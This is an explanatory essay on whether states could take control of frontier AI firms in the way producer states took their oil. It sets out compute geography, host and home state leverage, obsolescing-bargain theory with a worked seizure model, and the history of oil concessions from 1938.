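# Could states take control of frontier AI as producer states took control of their oil?

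## What states and AI firms need from each other

For much of the early twentieth century, Western companies produced the oil of the Middle East and much of Latin America under concessions, contracts that gave a company the right to find and sell a state's oil, usually for decades, in return for payments. Between 1938 and 1980 the producing countries' governments moved from collecting small royalties under these contracts to owning their oil industries. Most did so by nationalization, the transfer of a firm or its assets to state ownership, with or without compensation. They wanted the rent, which is the income from an asset above what it costs to keep it in production. If a well costs two dollars a barrel to run and the oil sells for ten, about eight dollars of each barrel is rent, and the company and the government can bargain over how to divide it.

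The usual explanation for the change is the obsolescing bargain, the claim that terms agreed before an investment become unstable afterwards because the investor can no longer easily leave. By then much of the investment is a sunk cost, spent on assets such as pipelines that the investor cannot move or resell for anything near what they cost. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares governments' current attempts to secure AI of their own with the earlier fight for sovereign oil.

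Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the firms that build them. The best-known American firms are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their Chinese rivals trail by several months or more, according to Brookings, a Washington research institution. A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model. Compute means the specialized chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. Comparisons with oil usually start with compute because it is bulky, very expensive and always located on some state's territory.

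### What a frontier AI firm needs, and who supplies it

Chips are the scarcest input at present. Chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures the AI industry. Google's and Amazon's chips make up much of the rest. All three companies leave the manufacturing to others, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Nearly all the memory that AI chips need comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In 2024 and 2025 a shortage of electricity was the main limit on new data centers, but in 2026, according to CNAS, the main limit has been chip production. A new chip factory takes two to four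 years to build, so a firm that wants more chips next year mostly has to outbid another buyer.

Most of the money for a data center also goes to chips. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), cites Bank of America research estimating that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost of a current data center. That equipment costs much the same everywhere, and firms replace it every three to six years. A government that wants to attract a data center can therefore do little to lower the largest expense. It can instead help the firm open the data center sooner, which depends mainly on access to electricity.

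The largest planned data centers will each draw several gigawatts, and a typical nuclear power plant produces one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries. In the American case, each year of delay cut about $550 million from a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, while doubling the price of electricity cut $441 million. They estimate that going from project approval to running chips takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The UAE figure leaves out any delay from the war with Iran. They call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private.

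Utilities and grid operators supply this power, though some developers now burn gas on site while they wait for a connection. Demand is growing fast enough to strain the suppliers. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centers will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. The United States and China would account for almost 80% of the increase. The strain is local, and in the paper's own projection, data-center demand reaches almost half of Ireland's generating capacity by 2030 but stays below a tenth of Texas's.

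Land costs little compared with chips, but only governments can grant permits. Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects. An American developer has to deal with several utilities, regional grid operators, regulators, landowners and local governments, and does best in places with favorable rules, such as Texas.

Capital comes mostly from the largest American technology companies, which pay out of revenue and, increasingly, by borrowing. Gulf states also offer capital, along with energy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Anthropic, for instance, relies on a very large Amazon cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana. Such a developer needs a cloud company's cooperation as well as a government's.

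Researchers and engineers can resign and move abroad. Universities and visas give governments influence over where these people work, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think hosting a lot of compute may help a country attract them.

Finally, customers determine whether these investments are profitable. In the Carnegie model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a data center's lifetime value, more than twice the 3.5% gained by locating it in the UAE instead of the United States. Governments affect revenue both by buying AI themselves and by setting the terms on which foreign firms may sell to their citizens.

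### Where the compute stands

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to the October 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The figures rest on customs records, which work well here because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacture. The American share is still rising, and was 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, which reported on the same research. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. Smuggled chips are harder to count, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions one estimate that over 450,000 were taken into China in 2024 and 2025.

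Other countries are far behind. The European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation.

The ownership of AI compute, like its location, favors the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Some of it is outside the United States, but all five companies are subject to American law.

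Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gets $828 billion by adding SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and using the top of each company's forecast. All five companies except Microsoft spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

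Firms have also promised money well beyond this year. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have made more than $3 trillion in future commitments, according to a Bloomberg count cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. That total includes some spending unrelated to data centers and mixes short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in AI computing at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. Chinese firms have much less to spend. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, by Brookings' figures, while Microsoft spent some $80 billion in 2025.

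### Host states and home states

A host state is the state where a firm's assets are located. A home state is the state where the firm has its headquarters and whose law governs it first. For most frontier AI firms, the home state is the United States or China. For OpenAI's planned Stargate UAE data center, the UAE is the host state and the United States is the home state. If OpenAI builds in Texas, the United States is both.

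The UAE has considerable bargaining power in such a project. Hosts can tax a data center, inspect it, and require its operator to take on local partners and keep certain data in the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a state can negotiate more easily with a company that has already invested in its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. But they add that a host does not automatically control the models that a foreign firm trains or runs there. The host depends on foreign suppliers for new chips, and its copy of a model soon becomes outdated unless the developer keeps updating it.

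Washington also has a say in which products reach a host country, because companies need an export license, or government permission, to ship controlled products such as advanced AI chips to a given buyer abroad. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern since 2022, and it can change the list of restricted products and destinations. A home state thus keeps some power over its firms' foreign projects that the host lacks. If an American company moves a planned data center from Texas to Abu Dhabi, the United States is still its home state.

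The United States is both host and home state for most of the assets in question. The leading developers and the main chip designer are American companies, and most of the data centers are in the United States. American officials can therefore put pressure on a firm through its headquarters and staff as well as its buildings. The firm has the protections of a domestic company, including access to American courts and a Congress it can lobby. China is also both host and home to its own developers, but with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

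Host and home states want many of the same things from AI firms. Both want the ordinary gains from a large investment, such as construction work, some permanent jobs and tax revenue. Tax may matter more than it used to if, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest, AI moves income from wages to company profits. Governments also want AI for military and intelligence use, and want to be sure that nobody can cut off their access in a crisis. Oil importers can fill storage tanks to prepare for a cutoff, but states can't stockpile AI capability in the same way because the service depends on running hardware and frequent updates.

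In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export control directive, ostensibly over cyber security. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats the episode as part of a dilemma facing every state without a frontier developer of its own. Such a state can rely on a supplier that answers to another government, or it can pay for a weaker system under its own control. Companies have responded to the demand for control by selling governments "sovereign" data centers, clouds and language models. Yew and colleagues argue that this turns sovereignty, a contested political value, into a product.

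### Degrees of state control

A government has several ways to get more from a firm without seizing it. The mildest are taxes and general regulation, which take part of the firm's income and set rules for its whole industry but leave other decisions to managers. Even these can be expensive for the firm. In the Carnegie model, withdrawing the usual state tax breaks from a 100-megawatt American data center would cut its lifetime value by about $338 million.

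Governments can influence a firm's particular decisions by letting it build, export or release something only if it meets certain conditions, such as taking a local partner or reporting on its work. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a condition of this kind. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that the order required developers of powerful models to report to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the US government direct private industry for national defense.

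An equity stake makes the state a part-owner, with a share of the profits and sometimes a vote or a veto. Such stakes have become common in Washington. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counts direct government stakes in more than a dozen companies and describes talks with OpenAI's chief executive about another. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the number of announced deals at about thirty. In the largest, the government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel and became its biggest shareholder, using money Congress had already set aside for chip subsidies.

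Compulsory priority or use is harsher, though it does not change who owns the firm. The state orders a private firm to fill government orders before all others, or to supply its product on terms the firm has refused. In February 2026 the US Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service, and eventually designated the company a supply chain risk. The blogger jhallard writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that it is still unclear how the Act could have applied. Safety commitments are limits that an AI firm says it will keep, such as a test before release or a use it will not allow. Firms write some of these commitments into their terms of service, so an order of this kind could override them directly.

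At the far end is ownership. The state takes the whole company or its assets, appoints the managers and keeps the rent.

A government does not have to go through these degrees in order, and more ownership does not always bring more control. A passive 10% stake may give officials less say over a company's plans than a license condition does. State control over a firm's decisions can also grow for years while ownership stays private, which is called soft nationalization. According to The Cairo Review, the United States is already moving in that direction. Officials could decide when a firm releases a model and who abroad can use it, even if its shareholders stayed the same.

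## The obsolescing bargain: how power shifts after an investment is made

How much a host state can get from a foreign firm depends on how much it needs the firm and how easily the firm can leave. Economists in the 1950s and 1960s treated this as a bargaining problem. The host has an opportunity, such as a copper deposit, but lacks the money or skill to exploit it, and the company has both. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, describe the range in which any deal must fall. At one end, the company earns just enough to cover its cost of capital. At the other, the host gains barely more than it would by leaving the copper in the ground.

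The economist Charles Kindleberger suggested in 1969 that the host's position in this range might improve with time. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard scholar who worked on concession contracts, made this a general argument in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. Theodore Moran's 1974 book on copper in Chile became its best-known case study outside oil.

### How a generous contract goes out of date

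Before anyone has dug or drilled, neither the host government nor the company knows what the ground holds, and the company can still take its money to another country. The government usually has no other way to get the mine built, so it offers low taxes and a long contract. The terms must also allow for failure: if the company expects one venture in four to succeed, that one must earn enough to cover all four, and a contract that allows this will look too generous to anyone who sees only the success.

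The company's bargaining position weakens once it has built. In the earlier example of a well that yields eight dollars of rent a barrel, suppose the company needs four of them to recover what it spent on drilling. Before drilling, it will refuse any contract that gives the government more than four. After drilling, it cannot get that money back by leaving, so it is better off pumping as long as it receives anything above the running cost. The government can then ask for five dollars a barrel, or seven, and the company will probably stay.

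When a foreign investment succeeds, its original terms become harder to defend. Large profits leave the country each year, and officials start to doubt that the company is still worth what it costs. This happens especially when the venture earns much more than either side expected, according to *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004). Tomz and Wright (2008) argue that opportunistic governments are most tempted to seize foreign investments in a boom, when payments to investors are highest, because seizure captures future revenue as well as this year's. But governments also seize assets out of desperation in bad years. In their model, which motive dominates depends on how much political leaders dislike risk.

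Meanwhile, local engineers and managers gain experience, local suppliers and competitors appear, and the government has people who can read the company's accounts. The host country then needs the company less, provided that local firms can obtain everything the business requires.

At that point the host asks for a new deal. It may raise taxes, demand a share of ownership or take over completely. Rich countries do this too. Britain changed its basic tax on North Sea oil several times, taking it from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982. Some governments have written the change into the contract from the start. The Andean Pact countries in South America required new foreign firms to sell 51% of their ownership over 15 to 20 years, though they later relaxed the rule.

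In 1971 the Chilean government nationalized the copper mines of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Kennecott lost its mines but recovered nearly the full value of its investment because it had built alliances inside Chile and abroad. Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing. Moran concluded that companies in such industries could protect themselves by putting less of their own money at risk and by making opportunism more damaging to the host country.

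### What slows the shift

Vernon thought companies could regain their initial advantage if their industry's technology became more demanding or if efficient plants grew larger. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, gives the example of oil, where companies recovered some of their bargaining power when production moved into deep water and when old fields needed more complex methods to keep producing. A host country that has learned to run older equipment may still need foreigners to run newer equipment.

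Control of markets also protects a company. Copper from foreign-owned mines often went into international markets that the mines' owners controlled, so a government that took over a mine could have trouble selling the metal. Companies can get similar protection by placing different stages of production in different countries, so that no single government can take over a complete business.

Companies know that a host government has a reason to treat existing investors well if it wants further investment. Moran found that chemical and petrochemical companies built in stages, even though this was not the cheapest engineering plan, so that they always had something new to offer when officials pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and Ottawa introduced its National Energy Program. It later revived the project in six stages.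 One executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there."

Help from the home state has a more mixed record. In 1962, after Brazil nationalized an American-owned telephone company and delayed paying for it, Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment. It required the president to suspend aid to any country that took American property and failed to meet its legal obligations within six months. The United States used it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalized the distribution facilities of three American oil companies. Sri Lanka then nationalized almost all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities, since it had already lost its aid. The United States gradually weakened the amendment and in effect dropped it in 1973.

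Treaties have since given investors a more regular form of protection. Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, argue that international investment agreements now shield companies from any renegotiation they do not want. A government that signs a bad contract may have to keep to it, even if prices soar or the deposit proves richer than expected. But as Thomas and Worrall noted decades earlier, an arbitration tribunal cannot extract more than the host is willing to pay, even though its judgment is legally binding.

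### When does a host prefer cooperation to seizure?

A short calculation shows how these forces combine. Suppose that a foreign firm's asset yields a rent of R each year and that the host state receives a share s of it. The host compares this income with what it would get by seizing the asset. The comparison depends on four other quantities:

- δ (delta), the host's discount factor, is what a dollar next year is worth to it today. If δ is 0.9, next year's dollar is worth 90 cents.
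- φ (phi) is the fraction of R that the host could earn by running the asset itself.
- d is the fraction of its earning power that a seized asset keeps from one year to the next.
- C is the one-off cost of retaliation, such as lost aid, lost loans or compensation that the host ends up paying.

If the host cooperates, the firm maintains and renews the asset, so the host receives sR every year. In today's money that income is worth

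sR + δsR + δ²sR + … = sR/(1−δ).

If the host seizes the asset, it earns φR in the first year, dφR in the second, d²φR in the third, and so on, and it pays C at once. That is worth

φR/(1−δd) − C.

The host prefers cooperation when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) and dividing by R gives the condition

s ≥ (1−δ)[φ/(1−δd) − C/R].

For an asset that lasts, such as a large ore deposit, d = 1. If δ is 0.9, the host earns half as much as the firm could (φ = 0.5), and retaliation costs one year's rent (C = R), the condition becomes s ≥ 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.40. With a rent of $100 million a year, seizure brings the host $50 million a year, which is worth $500 million in today's money, or $400 million after subtracting the cost of retaliation. A 40% share of the firm's rent is also worth $400 million, so the host does better to seize the asset if the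 contract gives it less than 40%.

These illustrative numbers describe no actual country, but they are useful for comparing the forces in Vernon's account. In the table, δ stays at 0.9 and d at 1, and one other thing changes at a time.

| Situation | Smallest share that keeps the host cooperating |
|---|---|
| Base case (φ = 0.5, C = R) | 40% |
| The host can barely run the asset (φ = 0.2) | 10% |
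| The host runs it almost as well as the firm (φ = 0.8) | 70% |
| The rent doubles and retaliation costs the same as before | 45% |
| Retaliation costs nothing | 50% |
| Retaliation costs three years' original rent | 20% |

Local learning makes the largest difference. For a lasting asset the condition simplifies to s ≥ φ − (1−δ)C/R, so each percentage point the host gains in its ability to run the asset raises the share it can demand by one point. Retaliation matters less because the host suffers it once but keeps the asset. A penalty worth a year's rent lowers the share the host can demand by only ten percentage points. The calculation also fits Sri Lanka, where the next seizure carried no further penalty once Washington had cut off aid, so C fell to zero.

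The result is a minimum for the host, and a government with other ways to press the firm may get more. The result also shows how both sides can lose. If the firm must keep 70% of the rent to recover its capital but expects the host to insist on at least 40% once the asset is in place, it will not invest, even though the project would have benefited both.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

Thomas and Worrall (1994) modeled what a company and a host could agree on if no court could enforce the agreement. Each year the company decides how much to invest, chance makes the year good or bad, and the host then decides how much of the output to take. The host can take everything, but then the company never invests again. A contract holds only if, in every kind of year, what the host receives now plus the value of what it would receive later is at least as much as the output it could seize.

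Under its best contract, the company at first invests less than it would if courts could enforce the deal, and it postpones its payments to the host. As those payments draw nearer, the host has more to lose by breaking the contract, so the company can safely invest more. Investment never falls and eventually levels off.

In one of their worked examples, good and bad years are equally likely, and a bad year produces no output. If the host's discount factor is seven-eighths, the company begins with about a quarter of the efficient investment (the amount it would choose if it did not fear seizure). It invests more after each good year and reaches the efficient level after three. The host receives nothing until the third good year. If the discount factor is five-eighths, investment never exceeds about 83% of the efficient level. The threshold in this example is two-thirds, and a government that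 values the future less than that can never attract full investment.

The company's expected future returns decline over time, as Vernon observed, but in this model nobody has broken a promise, because both sides agreed at the start that the host's benefits would come later. A rising host share is therefore poor evidence of bad faith by itself. The agreed delay also helps explain why governments give new investors tax holidays, temporary tax exemptions that leave the company with most of the early profits.

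Patience lowers the share of output a host needs in the Thomas and Worrall contract but raises it in the base case above. In Thomas and Worrall's basic model, equipment wears out within one year and the host cannot produce anything without the company, so seizure yields only one year's output. In the notation used above, φ = 1, d = 0 and C = 0, which reduces the condition to s ≥ 1−δ. A host with a discount factor of 0.9 then needs only 10% of the output each year. With a lasting asset, a patient host needs more, because seizure gives it a permanent income while the penalty comes only once. In the base case, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the required share from 40% to 30%. The required share therefore depends heavily on what the host could do with the asset after seizing it. AI chips, which firms replace every few years, have a d well below 1.

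Thomas and Worrall mention that a host might run the project itself with less efficient technology, which they say would add terms to the condition without changing the nature of their results. They also extend the model to durable equipment, which the host inherits if it seizes the project, and find that capital again builds up gradually.

Their model depends heavily on the threat that the company will never return, which they themselves question. The company might well come back after a seizure, because both sides would gain by starting again. A host that expects investors to return has less reason to fear losing them. In a simpler example without good and bad years, allowing for this raises the discount factor needed for full investment from 0.5 to about 0.71.

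### Tests in manufacturing

Evidence from outside oil and mining supports the idea that bargaining power affects what companies and governments get, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that this power moves steadily toward the host government.

Researchers rarely see the negotiations themselves, so most of them measure the result by the share of a subsidiary that the foreign parent owns. Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, did this for American companies in developing countries. Ownership also reflects what each side wanted in the first place, so they tried to correct for that by subtracting the average share that the same company held in its European subsidiaries, where governments seldom restricted ownership. They made a similar adjustment for each host country.

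Foreign ownership appeared to depend on the company's technology, how distinct its products were from rivals' and how many different products it offered. The subsidiary's exports to other parts of the company and competition from other multinationals also mattered. The size of the investment seemed to make no significant difference. This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the model in which a bigger sunk cost weakens the company's bargaining position, although many large projects were in countries with lenient ownership rules anyway.

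Kobrin ran a larger test with data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturing companies in 49 developing countries. He began with 203 large companies that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad, then removed mining and oil companies, conglomerates, and companies in industries that mainly export, such as aircraft. He surveyed those that had factories in developing countries. A parent cannot own more than 100% of a subsidiary, so a company with full ownership may have had more bargaining power than it needed to get it. Kobrin therefore used a Tobit model, a statistical method for data with this kind of limit.

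Kobrin's results supported the bargaining framework, but he did not find the built-in decline in companies' power that researchers had found in natural resources. Host governments may gain power when an industry's technology is mature and its factories are not closely tied to a worldwide production network. Where technology keeps changing and production is spreading across borders, the bargain goes out of date very slowly, and the companies' power may even grow.

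This conclusion needs some caution because Kobrin compared different industries and countries, which is weaker evidence about change over time than following the same companies for decades. A third of his observations came from Mexico and Brazil, though accounting for those two countries separately left nearly all of his results unchanged. The ownership measure is also rough because it doesn't show what each side wanted. A company that ends up with a 60% stake has done badly if it wanted 100% and the host wanted it to have 50%, but well if it wanted 66% and the host wanted it to have 40%.

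Studies that followed negotiations over several years found similar results. Vachani, a management scholar cited by Eden and colleagues, studied American, British and other European subsidiaries in India between 1973 and 1985, separating the result of a single negotiation from the trend over several. Companies with more advanced technology and larger investments did better at keeping their terms over the long run.

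The Mexican government's position with foreign carmakers was strongest before they entered, because they wanted access to Mexican buyers. Afterwards, the carmakers grew stronger as they built close relationships with local suppliers and dealers, who had their own reasons to support them. An investment can therefore also make the host dependent. Thomas and Worrall nevertheless think that the obsolescing bargain applies to manufacturing too, and that such opposing effects have to be especially strong to outweigh it.

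### Tests in electric power

Private power plants should be a good example of the obsolescing bargain, because investors build plants that cannot be moved and then rely on a contract with a state utility for 5 to 20 years to earn back their money. Such projects spread through developing countries in the 1990s. Investors closed almost $14 billion of deals in 1998 but only $3 billion in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Some plants failed badly, and governments renegotiated many contracts.

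Woodhouse (2005), in *The Experience with Independent Power Projects in Developing Countries*, argues that many analysts misread this record by treating every contract change as attempted expropriation. Copper companies in the 1970s usually bore the risk of falling prices, but private power companies shifted that risk to governments through contracts that guaranteed payment whether or not anyone needed the electricity. When a currency collapsed or demand fell, the government faced bills it could not easily pay and had to reopen the contract, even if it had no wish to exploit the investor.

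The Philippines renegotiated 29 of its 35 contracts, and investors continued to rate the country favorably. During the financial crisis its government had kept paying, sometimes for electricity that the plants never produced. Thailand's government went further and took on part of the exchange-rate loss that the contracts had assigned to investors, the opposite of what the obsolescing bargain would predict. Argentina froze prices and converted payments from dollars to pesos after its 2001 crisis, and investors in more than 30 infrastructure projects filed arbitration claims. In China, local governments could change the terms through yearly price reviews without cancelling a contract.

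The later stage of the research covered 13 countries. *IPP Study Case Selection and Project Outcomes* (Woodhouse, 2006) lists 34 projects, with results for investors that are positive in 22, mixed in eight and negative in four. Results for the host country's development are positive in only 14, mixed in 14 and negative in six. One Indian plant, GVK Jegurupadu, went through three renegotiations and still made enough profit for its owners to plan an expansion.

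So most investors did not lose out after building. But the ratings are judgments by researchers who did not always have access to the companies' accounts, and the list makes the investors' record look better than it was because it leaves out the Dabhol plant in India and the troubled projects in Pakistan and Indonesia. It also covers a short time, since 19 of the 34 had begun operating in 2001 or later and Vernon's process can take decades. The evidence is stronger against counting renegotiations as seizures than against the obsolescing bargain itself.

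Renegotiation is common in infrastructure. In GI Hub's *Summary data analysis*, which covers 146 partnerships between governments and private companies, a third of the projects were renegotiated, on average 3.6 years after the financing was complete. Some of these renegotiations came during construction, before the company had sunk its full investment, and investors often ask for the changes. To show that a bargain has become obsolete, a researcher has to find out who gained from the new terms and why the parties changed the old ones.

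### One decline or many negotiations?

By the time of these power projects, the wave of seizures that inspired Vernon's model had ended. Between 1960 and 1976, governments in 76 less developed countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership, according to earlier work by Kobrin. Thomas and Worrall, writing in 1990, found no major expropriations after 1978. They suggest several reasons, including a glut of raw materials that made mines less worth taking and governments' greater willingness to share risks with companies. Many governments also began to compete for foreign investment, and scholars had to decide how much of the model still applied.

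Ravi Ramamurti, a management scholar, argued in 2001 that Vernon had left out a level of bargaining. Before a company negotiates with a host, the host and home governments have often agreed on rules for foreign investment, either directly or through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization. Those rules, which include the treaties that Sauvant and Wells describe, limit what the host can later demand from any single company. This gives the home state a central role in the relationship, whereas Thomas and Worrall's model assumes that a company can expect little help from it.

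In a 2005 book chapter, Eden and colleagues go further in changing the model. They say that entry negotiations with national governments have largely disappeared, though cities still compete for factories with subsidies, and that the original terms seldom become obsolete. They keep Vernon's insight that each side's goals, resources and constraints determine the outcome, but drop the assumptions that bargaining is mainly about entry and ownership and that power must then shift to the host. In their political bargaining model, companies and governments negotiate repeatedly over taxes, trade, regulation and other policies, often for a whole industry at once.

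A government that wants its economy to compete internationally may share many of a foreign company's goals. Companies gain acceptance over time by working with local partners and building a reputation, so their bargaining power may weaken less than Vernon expected. Local consumers, unions and campaign groups also affect the bargain, because an elected government has to consider them.

Their account fits the Mexican car industry and Kobrin's results better than a steady decline in the company's power does. But it is too broad to predict the outcome of a new case, because it allows power to move either way and goals to either clash or agree. Eden and colleagues treat the obsolescing bargain as a special case, and the evidence suggests it is most likely to apply where sunk costs are large, the host can learn the technology and sell the products without the company, and the host needs little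 more foreign capital.

Domestic politics complicates all of these models. *Political economy of foreign direct investment in Latin America*, a review essay, criticizes newer research for focusing on external limits on governments and neglecting how domestic groups shape policy toward foreign firms. Some seizures followed revolutions or changes of regime, as in Cuba around 1960 and Chile in 1971. Kobrin's earlier work found that only a small minority of the countries that forced foreign firms out carried out mass expropriation for ideological reasons. Most of the others used expropriation as one of several ways to gain control.

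Even a government with purely economic motives may give the future less weight than the country would. The condition above uses one discount factor for the whole state, but the officials who decide whether to seize a mine may expect to lose office within a year or two. They would collect the first revenue from the mine and leave their successors to find the next investor.

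## How producer states took their oil from the companies, 1938 to 1980

Oil is the usual example of the obsolescing bargain, but in most producing countries the companies kept their bargaining advantage for decades. When Iran's parliament nationalized the industry in 1951, British Petroleum had oil fields and a huge refinery there that it could not move. Even so, almost nobody would buy Iran's oil, and three years later foreign companies were running the fields again. In 1970 Libya's government made foreign companies pay more without taking over any wells, and by 1980 most of the large exporters owned their oil industries. The companies had invested heavily in both Iran and Libya, but in 1951 they could replace Iran's oil and controlled nearly every route to a buyer, and by 1970 they had lost much of that protection.

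### How the Seven Sisters held power

From the 1920s to the early 1970s, seven companies dominated the oil trade outside the United States and the Soviet Union. Five were American: Exxon, Mobil, Texaco, Gulf and Standard Oil of California (Socal). The other two were Royal Dutch Shell and BP. Several had different names at the time, but this section uses the later ones. According to Petrini's *Public Interest, Private Profits* (2014), historians usually credit the companies' nickname, the Seven Sisters, to Enrico Mattei, the head of Italy's state oil company.

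The companies' concessions covered huge areas and lasted for decades. In 1933 Socal obtained a 60-year concession in Saudi Arabia, and after the first exports in 1939 the king enlarged it to 444,000 square miles, about the size of Texas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and New Mexico together. The company that held it became the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco. According to GAO's *Issues Related To Foreign Sources Of Oil For The United States* (1974), a report by Congress's auditing office, such concessions set no limits on production and required only nominal taxes. Some had another 20 to 40 years to run when new agreements replaced them in the early 1970s.

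The companies owned most of their Middle Eastern operations jointly. In the Iraq Petroleum Company, BP, Shell, a French company and an American group each held 23.75%, and the dealmaker Calouste Gulbenkian held the other 5%. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, part of a 1975 report by a US Senate subcommittee on multinational corporations, explains that the Americans had to accept the Red Line Agreement of 1928 to get in. In it, the partners promised not to compete with one another anywhere in the old Ottoman Empire, although the State Department had campaigned for an "open door" to Middle Eastern oil.

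In the same year Exxon, Shell and BP made the wider "As-Is" agreement. Each would keep its existing share of foreign markets, and they would supply one another and share facilities where this saved money. Other large American companies joined later.

Joint ownership also let the companies shift production between countries. Exxon and Mobil eventually had shares in oil production in both Iraq and Saudi Arabia, so a government that quarreled with them could lose sales to its neighbor.

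Socal and its partner Texaco found in Saudi Arabia that control of sales mattered as much as control of wells. In the mid-1940s they could produce a barrel for 33 cents and sell it for 90 cents, when the older companies were charging at least $1.30. But they had too few refineries and customers in Europe. One Socal director, Ronald Stoner, wanted to sell the cheap oil to smaller American companies and take markets from Exxon. His colleagues preferred to let Exxon and Mobil buy 40% of Aramco, the partners' Saudi venture, which they did in a deal signed in 1947. A Socal study had estimated that Exxon's outlets would raise Aramco's sales over the rest of the concession from 9.2 billion barrels to 18.8 billion. A Mobil executive hoped that Aramco's new pricing would steady the world price by keeping oil off the market.

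The US Justice Department brought an antitrust case against the American companies in 1953. It alleged that the seven controlled all foreign refining and the world's tankers and divided markets among themselves. The case ended ten years later in settlements that let joint production continue. Leonard Emmerglick, one of the prosecutors, called the settlements "cosmetic."

The companies' home states had a large interest in this system but seldom ran it. The British government bought a majority of BP in 1914 to secure fuel for the Royal Navy, then promised in writing to stay out of its commercial decisions. In 1943 President Roosevelt set up a government corporation to buy all of the Saudi concession. Socal and Texaco, which had wanted American aid for the Saudi king, refused to sell. Officials then asked for a third of the shares, and the companies refused that too. For most of the next 30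 years, Washington and London let the companies set prices and output and negotiate with host states themselves.

### Mexico and the equal split

In March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas ended a labor dispute between oil companies and Mexican workers by nationalizing the main American and British oil companies in the country. The companies then tried to make the seized property useless to Mexico. According to American Foreign Relations' *The origins of U.S. foreign oil policy*, they boycotted Mexican oil and pressed equipment makers not to sell to Pemex, the new state oil company.

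Mexico got through the boycott by using more of its oil at home and selling some to Germany and Italy. With war approaching, the Roosevelt administration did not want to push a neighbor toward the Axis powers, and it later accepted compensation far below what the companies had demanded. Mexico kept its industry but lost most of its share of the export trade.

The companies could manage without Mexican oil, but Venezuela mattered much more to them. Exxon's subsidiary there, Creole, was the largest producing company in the world and averaged 450,000 barrels a day in 1946, compared with 9,300 for Exxon's share of Iraqi oil. Venezuelan officials used the Allies' wartime need for oil to get better terms, and in 1948 a new law secured the government half of the industry's profits. The government could threaten to nationalize the industry, as Mexico had, but the companies could threaten to expand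 in the Middle East, where oil was cheaper to produce. To reduce that danger, Venezuelan officials traveled to the Middle East to tell governments there about the equal split.

King Ibn Saud of Saudi Arabia soon demanded the same terms. He threatened Aramco's concession, which American officials considered vital to their country. Aramco's owners resisted, and the State Department worried that this would harm relations with the king. Assistant Secretary of State George McGhee, who had made a fortune in oil, persuaded the US Treasury to accept a solution that cost the companies little.

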